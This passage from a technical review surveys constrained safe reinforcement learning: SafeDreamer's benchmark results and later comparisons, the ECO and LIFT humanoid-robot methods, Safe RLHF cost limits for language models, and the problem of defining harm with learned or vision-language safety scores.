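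The cost limits weren't quite equal, though. BSRP-Lag adds up cost in a way that makes a limit of 2 stricter for it than for LAMBDA. In the tasks with sensor readings, SafeDreamer had a limit of 0 while the baselines had 2, so some of its advantage in cost reflects the stricter limit. But a stricter limit usually lowers reward, so SafeDreamer's high reward is more impressive.

Huang and colleagues also changed the tasks. They added a rear camera to give the planning methods more information, and altered the sensor readings to make them easier for a model to learn. Every method had the same inputs, but the changes probably favor methods with a world model. SafeDreamer's scores also can't be compared directly with the SafePO scores above, because the tasks differ.

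The tests are too small to detect rare accidents. Five runs with ten test episodes each give 50 episodes per task. Even if all 50 were free of collisions, the true share of episodes with a collision could be about 6%.

### Later tests by other researchers

Several newer papers use SafeDreamer as a baseline, which gives a check on its scores under conditions that its authors didn't choose.

*FOSP* (2024), published at ICLR 2025, describes a method that first learns from stored data and then improves through practice. The tests covered five vision tasks, with 1 million training steps on stored data and 0.5 million steps of practice. SafeDreamer averaged a reward of 12.5 and a cost of 1.01, while FOSP averaged a reward of 16.6 and a cost of 0.54. The comparison favors FOSP because SafeDreamer wasn't designed to learn from stored data. SafeDreamer still had the lower cost on PointGoal1, at 0.02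 against FOSP's 0.2.

In a second test, SafeDreamer used planning and learned only through practice. After 0.5 million steps, a quarter of the training in the original experiment, it averaged a reward of 12.9 with a cost of 1.77. After 10 million steps, CPO reached a reward of 14.5 with a cost of 51.8, and PPO-Lag reached 7.5 with a cost of 27.7. These results support the SafeDreamer paper's central claim that its method has a far lower cost than older methods and needs much less experience.

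*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, gives the agent extra information during training, such as the exact positions of hazards. After training, the agent has only its camera. The lead author, Dongchi Huang, is a different researcher from Weidong Huang, but the paper shares a co-author, Chunhe Xia, with *SafeDreamer*. On three walking-robot tasks from another benchmark, Guard, SafeDreamer averaged a reward of 4.52 at a cost of 4.24, while PIGDreamer averaged 10.68 at a cost of 4.59. PIGDreamer more than doubled the reward at a similar cost, but took 28% longer to train.

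Both methods failed with a simulated humanoid, though their averages don't show it. SafeDreamer earned a reward of only 0.34 at a cost of 10.8, and PIGDreamer earned 2.09 at a cost of 10.56. The extra information also gave no advantage on PointButton1, where the obstacles move.

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) report the least favorable results for SafeDreamer in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ITES, uses one policy to choose safe intermediate goals and another to reach them. They tested it on two mazes for a four-legged robot and a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. SafeDreamer completed none of the three tasks, while ITES succeeded 88%, 35% and 42% of the time. SafeDreamer's cost was within the limit in one maze and in the pushing task, but in the maze this was mainly because the robot stayed still.

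The mazes reward the robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal. To get around a wall, it first has to move away and lose reward, so a policy without intermediate goals tends to get stuck. The other methods without intermediate goals mostly failed too. SafeDreamer's critics are meant to estimate outcomes beyond the 15 imagined steps, but here they evidently didn't guide it around the walls.

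Gorbov and colleagues also tested both agents on CarGoal1, using sensor readings and a cost limit of 40. SafeDreamer earned a reward of 6.6 at zero cost, and ITES earned 18.3 at a cost of 21.7. Both stayed within the limit, so ITES is much better by the rules of a CMDP, but someone who wanted no collisions at all would choose SafeDreamer. On these simpler tasks, SafeDreamer took 34 hours to train, compared with 12 for ITES, because its world model is larger.

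*RECREG* (2026) tests DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian, which is similar to BSRP-Lag but is not SafeDreamer itself. On PointGoal1, adding the penalty cut the rate of safety violations from 0.056 to 0.011, while reward fell from 22.2 to 19.1. On the more crowded PointGoal2, violations fell from 0.188 to 0.034 and reward from 20.6 to 12.7. The paper suggests that fluctuations in the penalty kept violations from falling further. Adding a Lagrangian penalty to DreamerV3 therefore doesn't guarantee nearly zero cost, and details such as BSRP-Lag's stricter way of adding up cost may matter a great deal.

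## Applying cost limits to humanoid robots and language models

Huang's two papers from 2026, ECO and LIFT, put learned policies on real humanoid robots. ECO uses only the cost limits from SafeDreamer, and LIFT uses only the world model.

### ECO: a limit on energy

ECO (energy-constrained optimization) teaches a humanoid to walk at a set speed on a fixed energy budget. The robot, BRUCE, is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. Huang and colleagues trained the policy in simulation, on 8,192 copies of the robot at once, and then ran it on the real robot without further learning. The policy has two limits:

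- Energy: the cost at each step is the total power of the leg motors, which is the sum of |torque × joint speed| over the joints. At a walking speed of 0.1 m/s the limit is 60 joules per 24-second episode, or 2.5 watts on average. (The paper's formula discounts energy by 0.90 per step, but 2.5 watts for 24 seconds comes to 60 joules only without the discount.)
- Asymmetry: the program swaps left and right in the robot's sensor readings, gets an action from the policy, and swaps left and right in that action. The cost is the squared difference from the action the policy takes without the swaps, so a policy that treats both legs alike has a cost of zero.

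ECO uses PPO-Lag, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each cost limit. The reward covers the rest of the task, such as keeping to the set speed and staying upright. Neither cost measures harm directly, though saving energy helps keep the motors from overheating.

To choose the energy limit, the team first trained a policy with ordinary PPO, which used about 100 joules per episode. They then trained ECO with limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules, looking for the lowest limit at which the robot still learned to stay on its feet as quickly as it had with PPO. The best compromise was 60 joules. A finer search, in steps of 10 joules, can find stable policies at about 50 joules.

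The team also tried the alternative of adding an energy penalty to PPO's reward, using nine weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Low weights didn't reduce energy use, and high weights made the robot unstable, so it often fell. Huang and colleagues say this happened because a reward weight has no simple relation to a physical quantity.

This doesn't prove that every fixed weight would fail, and finding ECO's limit took several training runs. ECO may also have succeeded because its multipliers start at zero, which lets the robot begin learning to walk before energy matters much, whereas a fixed penalty discourages movement from the start.

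The paper prints the multiplier update with the wrong sign:

λ ← max(0, λ − β (J_C − b))

Here β is the step size. Under this rule, λ would fall whenever the robot used too much energy. Since ECO starts λ at zero, λ would stay at zero while the robot was over the limit, and the limit would have no effect. The rule is almost certainly misprinted, because Huang and colleagues describe λ rising in their experiments when energy use is too high.

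On the real robot, they compared ECO with PPO and with model predictive control (MPC), which plans the robot's movements from a simplified physical model. These are averages over ten runs of ten seconds each:

| Method | Speed (m/s) | Motor power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| ECO | 0.122 | 1.75 |
| PPO | 0.126 | 3.91 |
| MPC | 0.124 | 9.12 |

Huang and colleagues write that ECO used about 2.3 times less energy than PPO and 6 times less than MPC. These figures come from a graph of single runs, while the averages in the table give 2.2 and 5.2. The team also selected runs with similar speeds, because the real robot didn't follow its speed commands exactly. The saving is large by either calculation, and in simulation the robot withstood pushes about as well with ECO as with PPO. It also learned to walk with straighter knees and lighter steps without being programmed to.

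### Five limits at once

A robot that works near people would need more than two limits. Huang and colleagues tried adding three that other researchers had already used on four-legged robots. The added limits cover collisions between the robot's own body parts, how fast its feet move while touching the ground, and how high it lifts its feet. The two-limit version used terms in the reward for these instead.

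The robot did worse with all five limits than with two. Episodes were much shorter, and none of the three methods tested (ECO, P3O and IPO) met the self-collision limit. P3O and IPO also missed the foot-speed limit, on which ECO did better. Removing the self-collision limit improved ECO's energy use somewhat, and removing the foot-speed limit as well made episodes longer, but the version with two limits was still the best. With only the energy limit, the robot walked unnaturally.

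The limits themselves were probably achievable. The team had set the three new ones at the values that the two-limit policy reached by the end of its training, so that policy should come close to meeting all five. The failure was therefore mainly one of training. Huang and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The costs differ greatly in size. The limit was 0.048 for self-collision and −528 for foot speed. A single network estimated all three new costs, and large costs can dominate its training, so it learns the small ones slowly. Rescaling the costs might help.
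- Self-collision is hard to predict from the information the network had. It received joint angles, and would have had to work out from them where each part of the body was. A separate critic or more information about body positions might help.
- A humanoid has a small base of support, especially on one foot. Few movements keep it upright, and each further limit makes the search for them harder.

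The self-collision limit is the most clearly about safety of the five. ECO is good evidence that a cost limit can carry over from simulation to a real humanoid, but weaker evidence that the method can handle a realistic list of safety requirements. Some limits would also have to change with the situation. Huang and colleagues point out that climbing stairs requires lifting the feet higher, so a robot might need to recognize stairs and relax its energy limit.

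### LIFT: exploring only in the world model

A policy trained in simulation may walk badly on a real robot and need further training there. To avoid the falls that random exploration can cause, LIFT (large-scale pretraining and efficient fine-tuning) confines the random actions to a world model:

1. Train a policy in simulation, with about a thousand or more robots in parallel.
2. Train a world model on the recorded data.
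3. In the new environment, have the robot take the policy's average action each time, with no randomness.
4. Update the world model with the new data, let the policy explore at random inside it, and improve the policy on the results. Then return to step 3.

Step 4 works only if the model predicts the results of actions that the real robot never tried. Huang and colleagues therefore built the model on the equations of motion:

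M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = Bτ + e

Here q describes the robot's position and posture, q̇ its velocity and q̈ its acceleration. M is the robot's mass matrix, C covers the forces that arise from its own motion, G is gravity, and Bτ is the effect of the motors. Engineers know all of these from the robot's design. A neural network estimates the unknown part, e, which is the effect of ground contact and friction. The program then solves for the acceleration and computes the next state. It ends an imagined run if the robot's height, tilt or speed leaves a set range.

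When the team replaced this physics-based model with a group of five neural networks trained on the same data, the policy failed to learn. Random exploration produced actions unlike any in the data, and for these the networks made impossible predictions, such as implausible body heights, which caused the critic's errors to explode.

SafeDreamer's world model is also purely neural, but its agent explores in the real environment, so its training data includes the results of unusual actions. LIFT goes without that data for safety and uses physics equations to make up for it. Those equations cover only the robot's own body. LIFT has no camera input, and its model can't predict that a person will step into the robot's path.

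For the real-world test, the team chose a policy that walked in two simulators but failed on a real Booster T1 humanoid. After updates using 80 to 590 seconds of data from the robot, the robot stood more upright, walked more smoothly and kept a steadier speed. The process took hours because the robot had to wait while the computer updated the model and the policy.

The robot couldn't measure its own height, so the team used a motion-capture system, which restricted it to a small area. Operators also supervised the robot and stopped any episode that looked unsafe, for example when it drifted toward an obstacle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even without random actions, the policy's own errors still carry risk. They suggest recovery policies and more cautious exploration as future work. A cost limit inside the world model, as in SafeDreamer, would be another natural addition.

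### Safe RLHF: a cost limit for language models

In the conclusion of the SafeDreamer paper, Huang and colleagues suggest using constrained optimization to make language models safer, "from the perspective of LLMs as World Models". They don't develop the idea, but they cite *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), in which the same Peking University group had already put a cost limit on a language model. Huang was not a co-author, but Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang co-wrote both papers.

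Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to score well on the reward model. A single ranking is a problem when a user asks how to become a serial killer, because the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. Dai and colleagues had people rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer as safe or harmful across 14 categories of harm.

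The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the rest trains a cost model C. For a pair in which answer y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model's loss is:

−ln σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − ln σ(s₁ C(y₁)) − ln σ(s₂ C(y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

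Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead and used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. Limiting the average is a weaker safeguard in Safe RLHF than in the robot tasks, where cost is never negative and a limit near zero keeps accidents rare. In Safe RLHF, safe answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. For example, nine answers at −2 and one at +10 average −0.8, which would meet a limit of zero. The method includes an adjustable margin, d, that can make the limit stricter.

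Three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful answers given by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's test set, according to human labelers. Human evaluators also found the answers more helpful. Part of the drop may come from better data, since from the second round the team added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues also tested seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. With extreme weights, the model lost either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This matches the results for energy penalties in ECO.

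### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers extended Safe RLHF and tried to fix its weaknesses. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that handle images as well as text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to add a missing formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

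Another problem is that the multiplier and the model can keep changing in response to each other. Some methods have guarantees only for the average over training, but a developer deploys the final model. The goal of *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) is therefore a method whose final model is provably stable. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

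The Peking University group's published reward and cost models are also still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to train a language model with only 70 million parameters. Reusing them saves a lot of labeling, but the new model then learns an older definition of harm, including its mistakes. On test data, the cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on all three rounds was wrong about the safety of about one answer in seven.

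The SafeDreamer team also suggested treating the language model as a world model, which none of this work does. The closest successor to SafeDreamer is in robotics, among vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which trains such models under a CMDP. *SafeDojo* (2026) adds a world model that generates video of the predicted results of the robot's actions. One network uses the video to estimate whether the robot is succeeding, and another uses the world model's internal state and the planned actions to estimate the chance of hitting an obstacle. A Lagrange multiplier balances task success against collision risk.

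SafeDojo calculates the cost of an imagined run by averaging over its 16 riskiest steps, so a short dangerous stretch isn't averaged out by a long safe one. In a simulated benchmark, its rate of collision-free success was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. It also had the best average on five tasks with a real robot arm.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

The main objection to applying this approach more widely is that someone must first define a cost that captures the harm. This was easy for ECO, because physics defines energy. SafeDojo learns to predict collisions from examples, but its designers had already decided that contact was the harm to avoid. Many harms are much harder to define. For example, passing a stopped school bus while children are crossing is dangerous even if the car hits nobody, but a cost that counts only collisions would be zero.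 Stricter limits, better multipliers and more accurate world models don't help with this, because they don't change how the cost is defined.

One reply is to let a model with broad knowledge of the world judge what is dangerous. In *VLM-SAFE*, Qu, Huang (Zilin, not Weidong) and colleagues (2025) tried this for simulated driving. They gave the view from a car's front camera and the car's speed to a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. It scored each scene from 0 for an imminent crash to 1 for an empty road. A world model based on DreamerV3 then learned to predict this safety score, α, along with reward and cost.

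The score determines how strongly the policy learns from reward in each situation. The weight of each example is:

(ε + (1 − ε) α) · exp(β A)

A measures how much more reward than expected the action brought, β sets how much A matters, and ε keeps the weight above zero. If ε is 0.1, a scene with a score of 1 keeps its full weight, and one with a score of 0.2 keeps 28%. The policy therefore puts less emphasis on reward in dangerous scenes.

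Adding the score to a version with only a Lagrangian cost penalty lowered the average cost in all six groups of driving tasks. On a four-lane road, for example, the average cost fell from 21.59 to 18.75. That was still far above the limit of 10, and the car completed only 20% of its routes there.

The reply also leaves much of the original problem in place:

- The method still needs a hand-written cost, which combines the risk of collision, the time left before one, the distance to other objects and departures from the lane. As Qu and colleagues prove, α doesn't change how the weights rank the actions within a scene. It can reduce the pull of reward near the school bus, but it can't tell the policy that braking is better than accelerating.
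- People also wrote the prompt that tells the vision-language model what to look for, with example scores for red lights, pedestrians and other hazards.
- The scores were least reliable in the most dangerous scenes. When a collision was imminent or had already happened, they sometimes stayed high. Qu and colleagues point to the limits of the model and to the front camera, which can't show a car hitting from behind. They used the simulator's own cost to detect these cases and capped the score at 0.4, the value their prompt gives for a yellow light. So the hand-written cost had to correct the model that was meant to make up for its gaps.

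*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) is a newer method meant to make such judgments more reliable. Tayal and Nambi consider free-form judgments from vision-language models too noisy for stable training, so they break the judgment into narrow questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to maneuver. They then calibrate the combined score against one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. On average over five sets of robot tasks, ShieldVLA had 57% less cost than SafeVLA and a higher success rate.

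People still write most of the questions, choose their weights and decide what the label means, but they no longer have to assign a cost to every step. Labeling a whole episode is fairly easy when the harm is a collision. Labeling language is harder. The people who labeled answers for Dai and colleagues agreed with each other about safety only 66.5% of the time.
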